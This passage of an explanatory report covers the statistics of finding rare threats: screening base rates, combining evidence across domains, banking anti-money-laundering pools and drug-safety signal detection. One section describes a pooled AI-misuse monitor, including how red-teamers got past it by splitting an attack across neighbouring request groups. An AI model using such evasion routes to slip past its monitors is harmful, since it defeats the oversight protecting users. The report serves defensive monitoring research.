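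The reply to the false-positive argument was that critics had imagined a single test applied once to everyone. Ted Senator, a data-mining researcher, illustrated this reply in *On the Efficacy of Data Mining for Security Applications* (2009) with an example of 3,000 terrorists among 300 million people. A single test that is 99.9% accurate would flag about 100 innocent people for every terrorist. Senator instead starts with a high-risk group that contains 5% of the population and whose members are ten times as likely to be terrorists. He then applies two independent tests that are 99% and 99.9% accurate.

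If "ten times" means ten times the population average, the group contains 15 million people, of whom 1,500 are terrorists. The two tests together wrongly flag one innocent person in 100,000, or about 150 people, and find almost all of the 1,500. The other 1,500 terrorists are outside the group, so the system never tests them and can find them only through their links to those it has caught. If the members of a five-person cell fall inside or outside the group independently of each other, the chance that all five are outside it is only about 3%.

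These results depend on the assumed accuracy and independence of the tests. If the same harmless habits trigger both tests, so that the second wrongly flags 10% of the innocent people who reach it instead of 0.1%, the number of false alerts rises from 150 to 15,000. Nobody in this debate had shown that a 99% accurate test for terrorists existed.

Links between people can also improve the scores. Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003), in *Information Awareness*, simulated 1,000 groups of five people and made 2% of the groups dangerous. A first test gave everyone a score, and a second pass averaged each person's score with their contacts' scores. An innocent person with a high score usually had innocent contacts with low scores, so averaging reduced the error. The second pass had a better ROC curve than the first at every threshold. However, most of the comparisons used the area under the curve,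 which averages over all thresholds, including many that would produce more alarms than reviewers could handle. Jensen and colleagues acknowledged that the method would barely help against people who act alone, and that it could fail if the first test made the same mistake about a group of similar, harmless people.

Both sides agreed on more than their language suggested. Senator conceded that pattern search was unlikely to work as the first step in screening a whole population, and argued that Jonas and Harper were really criticising one particular design. Taipale said that practical systems combine pattern searches with links from suspects. For example, software might search all frequent-flyer accounts for shared ones, then keep those connected to a suspect's phone number. They still disagreed about whether a statistical marker of risk could narrow the population enough to start an investigation,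 or whether investigators needed a fact about a particular person. Public evidence could not settle this. When senators asked whether data mining had prevented attacks, Harper (2007) answered that secrecy made it hard to determine even which programmes used it.

Language models have since weakened one part of the critics' case, because a model like the one Brown and colleagues used to judge groups of requests does not need to learn each pattern from past attacks. But someone still has to choose which of the billions of combinations the model reads.

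### What narrowing gains and what it misses

Suppose the organisation in the running example receives a tip that someone who visited a particular warehouse is preparing an attack, and 1,000 actors went there that week. If the tip is right, the base rate among those actors is one in 1,000 instead of one in a million. The same detector, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, then raises on average about one false alert and 0.9 true ones, so its precision rises from 0.09% to 47%.

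The organisation can also use a much lower alert threshold when it searches fewer cases. If it searches all million cases with the bell-curve detector, its 200 reviews a week allow a false positive rate of about 0.02%, at which the detector finds 53% of dangerous cases. If it searches only 1,000 actors, the same reviews allow a false positive rate of 20%, and the detector finds nearly all the dangerous cases among them.

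But most leads cover only some dangerous cases. The table compares three ways of using the 200 reviews when the organisation's leads point to 1,000 actors each week. In the last column, half of the reviews go to those actors and half to everyone else.

| Share of dangerous cases among the leads | Found by searching only the leads | Found by searching everyone alike | Found by splitting the reviews |
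|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 53% | 51% |
| 50% | 50% | 53% | 72% |
| 90% | 90% | 53% | 94% |

Splitting the reviews between leads and other cases helps a lot when the leads are good and does little harm when they are poor. Searching only the leads is best only if they cover nearly every dangerous case. The advantage would probably be smaller in practice, because the detector may raise more false alerts among a suspect's associates, who often share the suspect's habits but not the plan. A lead can also come from the monitor itself, as in the espionage campaign that Anthropic uncovered.

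A list of harmful combinations, written before anyone looks at the data, also narrows the search. In the running example, 100 listed quadruples would match only about one harmless case a week. A match is informative because each quadruple is rare and the organisation is checking only 100 of them. An equally rare quadruple found by searching all 41 billion would mean almost nothing. It would take 20,000 listed quadruples, but only two listed pairs, for harmless matches to use up the organisation's 200 reviews. Specific lists therefore produce far fewer alerts than general ones, as long as the listed activities do not usually go together for innocent reasons. The National Research Council gives the example of people in regular contact who acquire toxins or parts for explosives that their occupations do not require.

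The 20,000 listed quadruples are only about one in two million of those possible, and an attacker can avoid an exact match by replacing one step with an unlisted one. Accepting partial matches, as Magnet does, would catch some of these attackers. But in the running example, accepting any three of the four activities would multiply harmless matches by about 400, so 100 listed quadruples would produce roughly 400 false alerts a week.

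To anticipate new attacks with less work, Senator proposed breaking known ones into their necessary steps and recombining those steps. If an attack needs four steps and analysts know ten ways to carry out each, there are 10,000 versions to list. In the running example, these would match about 100 harmless cases a week, half of what reviewers can examine. This approach finds new arrangements of familiar methods but would still miss attacks that depend on an unfamiliar one. The National Research Council saw value even in lists of past attacks, because attackers who have to avoid repeating those attacks must use untested methods.

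It is hard to measure how many plans the leads and lists miss. The National Research Council recommended that experts also review a sample of cases the system had ranked as uninteresting, but admitted that the experts would have only a remote chance of finding a missed plan. In the running example, ten random reviews a week would find a dangerous case about once in 100,000 weeks. An organisation can instead add invented plans to its records and count how many the monitor finds, but this tests the monitor only against plans somebody has already imagined.

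## Adding up weak evidence from several domains

Leads and lists help an organisation decide which cases to search. Pooling information across domains can also strengthen the evidence about each case, because a weak sign in one domain may matter much more when other domains show similar signs.

### Multiplying likelihood ratios

Suppose payments and building access each have a monitor that flags 1% of harmless cases and 20% of dangerous ones. A flag from either monitor has a likelihood ratio of 20. If the monitors' errors are independent, both will flag 0.01% of harmless cases (1% × 1%) and 4% of dangerous ones (20% × 20%). A double flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of 400, which is 20 × 20. The same holds for any number of independent signs:

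posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₖ

In the running example, one flag raises the probability of danger from one in a million to about one in 50,000. Four independent flags on the same case have a combined likelihood ratio of 160,000, which raises the probability to about 14%.

The signs must be independent among harmless cases and also among dangerous ones. Otherwise the product counts some of the evidence twice.

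Waiting for four flags would miss nearly every plan, though, because only 0.16% of dangerous cases (20% multiplied by itself four times) would raise all four. A score just below a monitor's threshold is still some evidence of danger, and a system that counts only flags discards it. Adding the scores keeps it. Suppose a domain's scores form bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, around 0 for harmless cases and around d for dangerous ones. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio at score x is then:

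ln LR = x²/2 − (x − d)²/2 = d × x − d²/2

This is a straight line in x. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so when domains are independent and equally informative, adding their scores combines their evidence without losing any.

### Separation and the number of domains

The measure d′ (pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the average harmless score and the average dangerous score, in standard deviations. The bell-curve detector in the running example has a d′ of 3.61. Suppose instead that each domain on its own has a d′ of 1.5. The threshold that flags 1% of harmless cases then flags 20% of dangerous ones, which matches the monitors above.

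If k domains each have a separation of d, the average total score of dangerous cases is k × d higher than that of harmless ones. When the noise in the domains is independent, variances add, so the total has a variance of k and a standard deviation of √k. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation gives:

d′ of the total = k × d / √k = d × √k

Four domains therefore double the separation, and nine triple it. If the noise in every pair of domains has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the total rises to k + k(k − 1)ρ, and the separation becomes:

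d′ of the total = d × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

The organisation can do 200 reviews a week, which limits the false positive rate to 0.02%. This puts the threshold 3.54 standard deviations above the average score for harmless cases. The table shows how many dangerous cases score above the threshold.

| Domains | Correlation of noise | d′ of the total | Dangerous cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1.5 | 2% |
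| 4 | 0 | 3.0 | 29% |
| 9 | 0 | 4.5 | 83% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 2.6 | 18% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 5% |
| 9 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 6% |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 2.1 | 8% |

If one dangerous case occurs each week, a single domain would find about one a year and four independent domains would find about fifteen. If the noise has a correlation of 0.5 across domains, four domains would find two or three a year, and adding more domains of the same kind could not raise the share of cases found above 8%.

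Correlated noise is likely because one harmless event often affects several kinds of record. Someone who moves to another city changes their spending, travel and phone calls in the same month. An organisation that assumes independence would treat these changes as three separate reasons for suspicion. Organisations can measure the correlation from their ordinary traffic, since nearly all of their cases are harmless.

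Correlation can also help when only some domains carry the signal. Suppose four domains have noise correlated at 0.5 and the plan raises the score in only one of them. The other three scores indicate how unusual the person's week was in general. Subtracting a quarter of each from the informative score cancels part of the shared noise and raises d′ from 1.5 to 1.9. To do this, the analyst has to know which domain's score the plan raises.

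### When extra domains dilute the signal

Including domains that contain no trace of the plan adds noise but no signal. Suppose an organisation sums nine independent domains, but a plan leaves traces in only two of them, each with a d′ of 1.5. The plan raises the mean of the total by 2 × 1.5 = 3, and the total's standard deviation is √9 = 3. The total therefore has a d′ of 1.0, which is worse than either informative domain alone. A plain sum of nine domains beats a single informative domain only if the plan leaves traces in at least four.

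| How the organisation combines nine domains | Dangerous cases found at a false positive rate of 0.02% |
|---|---|
| Adds all nine scores | 0.6% |
| Uses the highest of the nine scores | 1% |
| Uses one informative domain alone | 2% |
| Adds the two informative domains | 8% |

If the organisation knew how informative each domain was, it could multiply each score by that domain's d′ before adding. With independent noise, the d′ of the total would then be the square root of the sum of the squared d′ values. An uninformative domain would get a weight of zero, so it would not dilute the total. Dilution therefore happens because the organisation doesn't know which domains will show signs, and these differ from plan to plan. A model can learn good weights from past cases, but dangerous combinations are usually too rare to provide many.

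### Detecting that something is present

*Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) studies an extreme form of this problem, in which a few scores among a very large number are slightly raised and nobody knows which. One of its examples is the early stage of a biological attack, when a few places in a region report somewhat more of a symptom than usual but none stands out.

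Their model has n independent scores, and the analyst has to decide which of two worlds produced them. In one, all the scores come from a bell curve centered on 0. In the other, a small fraction ε comes from an equally wide curve centered on μ, which plays the role of d′.

The method takes its name from the statistician John Tukey, who told students about a young psychologist who ran 250 tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey suggested testing whether the number of significant results is itself surprising, by measuring the excess in standard deviations:

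HC = √n × (share of scores significant at level α − α) / √(α(1 − α))

The psychologist's results give −0.4, and he would have needed 20 significant tests to reach Tukey's rough standard of 2. Donoho and Jin calculate this value at every significance level α up to a chosen limit and use the highest result. The analyst therefore does not need to know how many scores are raised or by how much.

To find out when detection is possible, they write the rarity and strength of the signal in terms of n:

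ε = n^(−β), with β between 1/2 and 1

μ = √(2r × ln n), with r between 0 and 1

A higher β means a rarer signal and a higher r a stronger one. The detection boundary is the strength required at each level of rarity:

ρ\*(β) = β − 1/2, for 1/2 < β ≤ 3/4

ρ\*(β) = (1 − √(1 − β))², for 3/4 < β < 1

As n grows, the error of higher criticism in telling the two worlds apart shrinks to zero if r is above the boundary, while every test becomes as bad as guessing if r is below it. Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of all the p-values, fails throughout this range because the harmless scores obscure the signal. Looking only at the highest score works as well as higher criticism when β is at least 3/4. Among a million cases, higher criticism therefore has an advantage over that simpler test when between about 32 and 1,000 are dangerous.

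The boundary is a limiting result, and a million cases is not close to the limit. For 100 dangerous cases in a million, the formula gives a minimum μ of about 2.1, but at that separation the expected excess never exceeds about 0.6 standard deviations. Donoho and Jin warned that the samples needed near the boundary can be enormous, and they did not settle whether their own examples were realistic uses.

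They also simulated an easier problem, with 1,000 raised scores in a million and a μ of 2.04. The table gives the expected counts for that setting.

| Threshold | Alerts if all cases are harmless | Alerts with 1,000 dangerous cases | Excess in standard deviations | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.04 | 20,675 | 21,154 | 3.4 | 2% |
| 3.09 | 1,001 | 1,147 | 4.6 | 13% |
| 3.54 | 200 | 267 | 4.7 | 25% |
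| 4.08 | 23 | 43 | 4.4 | 48% |

At a threshold of 3.09, the organisation could be nearly certain that dangerous cases were present. But 87% of its alerts would be false, and 853 of the 1,000 dangerous cases would raise no alert. Raising the threshold to 4.08 would make about half the alerts true, but only 2% of the dangerous cases would raise one. To find half of the dangerous cases with no more false alerts than true ones, the organisation would need a μ of about 3.3.

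Donoho and Jin therefore distinguish signals that an analyst can only detect from stronger ones that the analyst can also locate. For very large n, the dividing line is r = β. About n^(1 − q) harmless scores exceed a threshold of √(2q × ln n), and there are n^(1 − β) dangerous cases. Dangerous cases outnumber false alerts only if q is greater than β, and most dangerous cases exceed the threshold only if r is greater than q, so meeting both conditions requires r to be greater than β. When r is between ρ\*(β) and β, the analyst can tell that dangerous cases are present but cannot pick out most of them.

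Such a result could justify more review capacity or a search for a common cause, but it does not justify suspecting any particular person whose score is slightly high. The same excess could also arise without any harmful activity. A million harmless cases would produce it if the true false positive rate at a threshold of 3.09 were 0.115% instead of 0.1%. Benign coordination could also produce it, for example if a public holiday changed many people's behaviour at once.

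Higher criticism offers even less in the running example, where one case in a million is dangerous. That corresponds to a β of 1, at which the dangerous case has to score higher than nearly every harmless one to be detected. The organisation can find a case like that by looking at the highest scores.

The method could be more useful within a case. If the n scores are hundreds of signs about one actor, a high value of HC flags that actor but doesn't identify the activities responsible. The organisation would have to repeat the test for a million actors, so it would need a very low false positive rate. Donoho and Jin show that a single tiny p-value can make HC very large by chance. The probability that HC exceeds a high value t by chance is roughly 1/t², so a false positive rate of 0.02% would require a threshold of about 71, far above Tukey's 2. They therefore recommend a version that ignores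 p-values below 1/n, which makes extreme values much rarer.

### A monitor that groups requests across accounts

Brown and colleagues' system limits dilution by adding up the scores of only the most suspicious requests in a group. To form the groups, it converts each request and the conversation so far into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then adds the request to the group with the nearest centre, or starts a new group if no centre is close enough. A high score on a single request can trigger a review by the second language model. A group's total score can also trigger a review, but only if the group contains enough suspicious requests. The second model then allows or refuses the request.

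Comparing a request with group centres takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier conversation. Few requests reach the second model, so the delay for about 99% of traffic is close to that of a standard monitor.

The tests used 50 attack campaigns hidden in harmless traffic from public collections of coding and web-browsing tasks, and were repeated five times with different harmless traffic. Both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, so newer models might do better.

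| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Pooled | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Pooled | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Pooled | 85.0% | 4.30% |

At 1.47%, the pooled monitor caught about five more campaigns in 50 than the standard one. When both caught 85% of campaigns, the pooled monitor refused less than half as many harmless conversations. It also caught attacks about 30% earlier, which matters when each further step does more damage.

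Converting these rates to d′ gives a rough idea of how much evidence the grouping added. At 1.47%, d′ is 2.3 for the standard monitor and 2.6 for the pooled monitor. By the square-root rule, an increase of that size would take about a quarter more independent evidence. The comparison is loose because the two rates use different units, but the other rows suggest similar gains.

If each case in the running example were a single conversation, a false positive rate of 1.47% would produce about 14,700 false alerts a week, more than 70 times what the reviewers can examine. About one alert in 22,000 would be true. The system refuses requests automatically, so its mistakes would mostly harm users, unless an organisation used it only to choose cases for a two-stage review.

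Brown and colleagues did not test false positive rates as low as 0.02%. If the bell curves remained accurate that far into the tails, the pooled monitor would catch about 17% of campaigns at that rate and the standard one about 11%. Their harmless traffic also came mostly from ordinary programming and browsing. Real traffic includes legitimate work by security professionals that resembles an attack, and according to the instructions for the second model, its policy can block such work.

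Six testers with full access to the monitor's internal scores spent two months trying to defeat it. They found that it sometimes split one attack between neighbouring groups, and that it kept ambiguous requests in memory too long, which caused false alarms. The final design addresses both problems, although a determined attacker can still hide some evidence. The monitor became more likely to flag harmful requests as related activity accumulated in other sessions, but the flagging rate stopped rising as a single conversation grew longer. This fits the calculations above, because repeated signs within one conversation are probably more strongly correlated than signs from separate sessions.

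### Pooled monitoring in banking

Money launderers often move funds through accounts at several banks, each of which sees only part of the chain. Most alerts that banks produce on their own are false. *Wetsvoorstel plan van aanpak witwassen*, a leaflet from the Dutch Banking Association (NVB), puts the share of false alerts at 95%, out of millions of alerts a year. That is a precision of 5%, though bankers often call it a false positive rate of 95%.

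The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, has tested pooling on synthetic data in two projects. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* (2023) simulated two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses using 29 financial institutions in six countries. The team planted money-laundering schemes in the data and compared three views of it: each institution alone, each country as a whole, and all six countries together.

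Simple rules applied by each institution alone found at most 25% of the launderers. Machine learning found more than twice as many, also without pooling records. A graph neural network, which learns from the links between accounts, found about 80% using records from all six countries. Compared with the rules, machine learning cut false positives by about 40% within single institutions and by about 75% with records from a whole country.

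The web page for the BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* reports up to three times more laundering found and up to 80% fewer false positives. These figures compare machine learning on pooled data with rules on unpooled data, so they combine the benefits of a better model and more data. For every 100 false positives from the rules, machine learning produced about 60 without pooling and 25 with data pooled nationally. Pooling therefore removed a little over half of the false positives that remained after the change of model. Compared with machine learning without pooling, it raised detection by a factor of at most about 1.6.

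The project also tested ways to protect customers' privacy. When institutions encrypted or blurred their data before pooling it across borders, the best model still found about 75% of launderers, with 80% fewer false positives than separate rules. In another arrangement, institutions kept their records and shared only what their models had learned. This method found just under 70% of launderers, but it reduced false positives by only 40%, no more than machine learning had achieved within single institutions. The model missed many links between launderers because the institutions had not combined their records.

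Aurora's design favoured pooling. Its planted schemes were complex networks that crossed institutions and borders, its data had no gaps, and every institution used the same format. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha*, run later with the Bank of England, found a smaller benefit under different conditions. Its synthetic data covered 1.8 million accounts at eight banks and 308 million transactions over a year, and 1% of the accounts were illicit. The banks could see their customers' details and all their payment methods. The payment system's operator could see transfers between all the banks, but only the time, amount, purpose and coded account identifiers for each one.

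Each detector flagged the riskiest 1% of accounts. Since 1% were illicit, its precision was about the same as its sensitivity.

| Detector | Illicit accounts found | New kinds of scheme | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks alone | 44% | 33% | 56% |
| Payment system alone | 39% | 31% | 61% |
| Banks using the payment system's scores | 49% | 41% | 51% |

Under the bell-curve model, two independent sources would together have found about 70% of illicit accounts. These two found only 49%, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.65 between them. The correlation is probably this high because both sources recorded some of the same payments. Pooling them helped most with schemes that used many accounts at different banks, and less with those that relied on cash or involved few accounts.

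Letting each bank's model learn from past cases when to rely on the payment system's score worked better than taking the higher of the two scores. A model that had no labelled examples and looked for unusual accounts found only 6% of illicit ones, and 92% to 95% of its alerts were false.

Illicit accounts in Hertha were also 10,000 times as common as dangerous cases in the running example. When the payment system flagged only its 500 riskiest accounts, about 0.2% of those it scored, 5% of the alerts were false. That implies a sensitivity of about 19% and a false positive rate of about 0.01%. With one dangerous case in a million, the same rates would produce about 100 false alerts a week and one true alert every five weeks. The reviewers could handle that many alerts, but precision would fall from 95% to about 0.2%.

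ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank founded Transaction Monitoring Netherlands in July 2020 and pooled real payment data through it (Siegers, 2024, *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands*). Together the five banks handled 9.8 billion payments a year, according to Computer Weekly's *Dutch banking's transaction monitoring utility gets green light*. In 2023 the scheme covered only payments by businesses. The banks replaced names and account numbers with codes before sending the data, so that the organisation could search for suspicious patterns without knowing whose payments they were.

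*Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations* (O'Donoghue, 2024) reported that the banks decided in July 2024 to wind down the scheme because it was incompatible with a new EU regulation on money laundering. *TMNL adapts its operations to the AMLR* (The Paypers, 2024) describes a plan to stop the existing work and redesign it for the regulation. The regulation will apply from 10 July 2027, according to *European AML/CFT framework*, a page from the Dutch central bank (DNB). The banks said their work had shown substantial potential, but the announcement gave no figures for detection or false alerts. Because the closure was a legal decision, it is not evidence that pooling failed to find launderers.

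The legal dispute was partly about how many people's records the banks could combine. Nextens, a Dutch publication, reported that privacy bodies had criticised the scheme as mass surveillance. *Verschillen en overeenkomsten bepaling over gezamenlijke transactiemonitoring uit het AML-pakket*, an official comparison of the Dutch and EU rules, explains that a Dutch bill would have let banks pool all customers' transactions, except those of private individuals below €100. The EU regulation lets a wider range of businesses take part but limits sharing to higher-risk customers and those whose risk needs further investigation. That limit should raise the base rate among the pooled cases and reduce false alerts. But it also excludes customers who look ordinary to their own bank, including the launderers that pooling was supposed to help find.

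## How drug-safety agencies rank suspicious pairs

Drug-safety agencies have used statistics since the 1990s to search pooled records for signs that a medicine causes harm, and some publish how many alerts they review and the outcomes. Because a medicine may cause a harm so rare that no doctor sees it twice, agencies collect reports from many countries and look for pairs of a medicine and a medical event that appear together unusually often. These pairs are easier to find than dangerous combinations of activity, because a pair has only two parts and a harmful medicine keeps harming people until somebody notices.

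### Counting reports in a two-by-two table

Clinical trials are usually too small to reveal rare harms, so agencies rely on spontaneous reporting, in which patients, doctors and manufacturers report harms they suspect a medicine caused. EudraVigilance, the European database run by the European Medicines Agency (EMA), held about 31 million reports on nearly 18 million incidents at the end of 2025, according to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). Each report records a suspicion, and the patient's illness or another medicine may be the real cause.

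Analysts score drug-reaction pairs rather than patients. Suppose a database holds 1,000,000 reports, of which 2,000 name drug X, 1,000 name reaction Y and 10 name both.

| | Reaction Y | Other reactions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | a = 10 | b = 1,990 | 2,000 |
| Other drugs | c = 990 | d = 997,010 | 998,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the share of drug X's reports that name the reaction with the same share for all other drugs:

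PRR = (a / (a + b)) / (c / (c + d)) = 0.5% / 0.099% = 5.04

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares:

ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = (a × d) / (b × c) = 5.06

The two are almost equal whenever the reaction makes up a small share of reports. Analysts can also compare the observed count, O, with the count they would expect if the drug and the reaction were unrelated. Reaction Y appears in 0.1% of all reports, so chance predicts that it will appear in 0.1% of drug X's 2,000 reports:

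E = (a + b) × (a + c) / N = 2,000 × 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 2

The observed count is five times the expected count. All these disproportionality measures describe how often people report a reaction, so a ratio of five does not mean that drug X makes the reaction five times as likely.

A 95% confidence interval indicates how precise the ratio is. For the ROR, analysts calculate it on the logarithmic scale:

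ln ROR ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

In the example, the interval runs from 2.7 to 9.5. Its width depends almost entirely on the smallest count, a. The formula is an approximation that fails when a is very small. If a drug and a reaction each appear in 100 of the million reports and appear together in only one, the expected count is 0.01 and the ROR is 102. The formula then gives a lower limit of 14, which looks conclusive although it is based on a single report.

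### Shrinking ratios that rest on few reports

The information component (IC) solves this problem by adding half a report to both the observed and the expected count:

IC = log₂((O + 0.5) / (E + 0.5))

An IC of 0 means that people report the pair as often as expected by chance, and each additional unit doubles the ratio of observed to expected reports. Adding 0.5 to both counts barely changes the ratio when the counts are large but pulls it strongly toward 1 when they are small.

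The constant comes from Bayesian statistics. *Comparison of Data Mining Methods for the Signal Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2020) sets out the calculation. Let λ be the true ratio of observed to expected reports, so that O varies randomly around λ × E. Before seeing the data, the analyst assumes that λ follows a gamma distribution, a skewed curve over positive numbers, with a mean of 1. This assumption carries as much weight as having seen half a report where half was expected. Adding the real counts gives a gamma distribution with shape O + 0.5 and rate E + 0.5, whose mean is the shrunk ratio (O + 0.5) / (E + 0.5). The lower bound is the value that λ has a 2.5% chance of falling below. The pair raises an alert if this bound is above 1, which is the same as the lower bound of the IC being above 0.

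| Observed | Expected | Raw ratio | Shrunk ratio | 95% interval | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 2.9 | 0.2 to 9.2 | No |
| 3 | 0.01 | 300 | 6.9 | 1.7 to 15.7 | Yes |
| 10 | 2 | 5 | 4.2 | 2.1 to 7.1 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 900 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.04 to 1.18 | Yes |

In the first row, shrinkage cuts a raw ratio of 100 to 1.5 / 0.51, or about 2.9. The interval extends well below 1, so the pair raises no alert. Ten reports where two were expected give 10.5 / 2.5 = 4.2, with a lower bound of 2.1, so that pair raises an alert. Two reports can never raise an alert, because the lower bound is only 0.83 even when the expected count is close to zero. *The role of antipsychotics and other drugs on the development and progression* gives the same reason for using 0.5 in a measure for two drugs taken together. As the last row shows, an alert means the excess is unlikely to be due to chance,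 but the excess may still be small.

The first row has the same counts as a new quadruple in the running example. Shrinkage would correctly dismiss almost all such quadruples, but it would also dismiss the one that belongs to a real plan.

The statistician William DuMouchel proposed another method, the gamma-Poisson shrinker, which uses the database to determine how strongly to shrink the ratios. It assumes that the true ratios of all pairs come from a mixture of two gamma distributions. One might describe the many pairs with ratios near 1, and the other a minority with higher ratios. Software chooses the shape and rate of each distribution, and the share of pairs in each, to make the counts in the whole database as probable as possible. Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes because the prior assumption comes from the data.

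For each pair, the method calculates two shrunk ratios, (α₁ + O) / (β₁ + E) and (α₂ + O) / (β₂ + E), where α and β are the shape and rate of each distribution. It gives more weight to the distribution that better explains the pair's count. Analysts usually look at EB05, the value that the true ratio has a 95% chance of exceeding. The method strongly shrinks ratios based on small counts if a database contains few real associations, whereas the IC applies the same shrinkage in every database.

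### Alert rules and their errors

*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a review by drug-safety researchers, lists the usual alert rules.

| Measure | Usual rule for an alert |
|---|---|
| PRR | Ratio of at least 2, chi-square of at least 4 and at least 3 reports |
| ROR | Lower 95% limit above 1 and at least 3 reports (sometimes 5) |
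| IC | Lower 95% limit above 0 |
| Gamma-Poisson shrinker | EB05 of at least 2 |

Chi-square measures how far the table departs from what chance predicts, and a value of 4 corresponds to a p-value of just under 5%. The pair of drug X and reaction Y has a chi-square of about 28, so it meets the first three rules. The PRR and ROR rules require at least three reports to limit false alarms from small counts, which shrinkage does automatically. In the review's terms, a pair that meets a rule is a "signal of disproportionate reporting". It becomes a safety signal only if someone judges that the association is new and plausible enough to investigate.

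In *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances* (2021), Khouri, Nguyen and colleagues tested two of the rules on VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database. The test set had 165 pairs that earlier research had classed as true reactions and 234 that it had classed as false. The ROR rule missed 36% of the true pairs and flagged 7% of the false ones, and the IC rule performed almost identically. An alert therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 9, so if 1% of pairs were true, precision would be about 8%.

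Khouri and colleagues also ran each measure in seven versions, for example with reports from the United States only or from health professionals only. About 60% of the pairs raised an alert in some versions and not in others. The most permissive version counted every drug the patient was taking, not only those the reporter suspected. It reduced the ROR rule's misses to 24% but flagged 38% of the false pairs. Researchers can therefore often get the answer they prefer by trying several versions and publishing one, so Khouri and colleagues want them to register their methods in advance and report several analyses. Agreement between versions also helped distinguish true pairs from false ones. The typical true pair raised an alert in five of the seven versions and the typical false pair in none, although the versions are far from independent because they share many reports.

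EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) concludes that the choice of threshold affects performance more than the choice of measure. To reduce false alerts, it recommends raising the minimum number of reports rather than the minimum ratio. Disproportionality correlates with the real increase in risk, so a higher minimum ratio could hide medicines that raise a risk only modestly.

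### What happened to EMA's alerts in 2025

*The Impact of Mandatory Reporting of Non‑Serious Safety Reports to EudraVigilance* (Candore, Monzon and colleagues, 2021), written by EMA staff, describes the rule the agency applies to EudraVigilance. Software calculates the ROR separately for five regions of the world. A pair raises an alert if, in at least one region, the ROR's lower limit is above 1 and there are at least five reports, or three for medicines under additional monitoring. The event must also be on a list of medically important events, which removes many alerts about minor complaints.

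For medicines centrally authorised in the EU, this rule produced 30,483 alerts from all reports in the database up to mid-2019. Only 13.6% matched reactions listed in the medicines' official product information. Candore and colleagues counted the rest as false positives, but a reaction can be real before it is listed. To check, two assessors examined 40 of the unlisted alerts, chosen for their high ratios, and found none worth pursuing. Even if the 40 had been a random sample, this result would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with up to about 7% of unlisted alerts being worth pursuing.

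The rule found only 11.2% of listed reactions, mainly because 81% of them had never appeared in a spontaneous report. Many listed reactions are already known from trials. The rule found 26% of the reactions discovered or confirmed after a medicine went on sale, but only 4.2% of its alerts were true if we count just these reactions as true.

Staff review only some statistical alerts in detail. In 2025 the software produced 14,555 monitoring reports on 2,799 substances, and EMA and national authorities screened the reports for pairs that deserved a closer look. The table shows that year's work through to the EU's safety committee, the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee.

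| Stage in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Reports received about medicines on sale | 1,765,581 |
| Potential signals that EMA reviewed in detail | 1,201 |
| – closed | 894 |
| – still under review at the end of the year | 175 |
| – kept under observation | 99 |
| – sent to the safety committee | 33 |
| Signals the committee assessed, including 27 from member states | 60 |
| – led to changed product information by the end of the year | 26 |

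Dividing the count at one stage by the count at another can mislead, because the stages count different things. The reports describe about 1.13 million incidents, while the 1,201 potential signals are pairs, which may draw on reports from many years. About 68% of these pairs came from screening the database, 27% from scientific literature and 4% from other regulators. The pairs involve only centrally authorised medicines. National authorities screen most other medicines, and their 27 signals are added to the count only at the committee stage.

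EMA sent 2.7% of the pairs it reviewed to the committee, and this share has been fairly stable over time. The share does not measure the precision of the statistical rule, because staff had already discarded many alerts and almost a third of the pairs came from other sources. But it suggests that an organisation can keep reviewing alerts for years when about 97% lead to no referral, whereas Axelsson expected a lone security officer to start ignoring them. The counts do not show whether tired reviewers closed any real signals by mistake.

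A closed alert may still reflect a real harm. Before EMA sends a pair onward, its staff check whether the association is new and whether the reports are good enough to support it. They may close an alert because the product information already covers the reaction, in which case the alert was right but added nothing new. They may also close one because the reports are too thin to judge, and the pair may be flagged again when more arrive. A detector trained to treat every closed alert as harmless would learn to miss some real harms.

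The committee can also do more than confirm or dismiss a signal. Of the 60 signals, 21 were still under assessment at the end of the year. For 12 others, including a possible link between high-dose folic acid and cancer, the committee considered routine monitoring sufficient. Some signals led to changes in product information, including warnings about appendicitis with the antipsychotic clozapine and eyelash growth with the cancer drug afatinib. One signal, about older people who needed hospital treatment after receiving a live chikungunya vaccine, led to a formal safety review.

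EMA's *Signal management* describes a list of serious conditions that medicines often cause. Staff examine reports of these conditions even if the pair does not meet the statistical rule. Like the leads in the running example, the list directs attention to where the base rate is higher.

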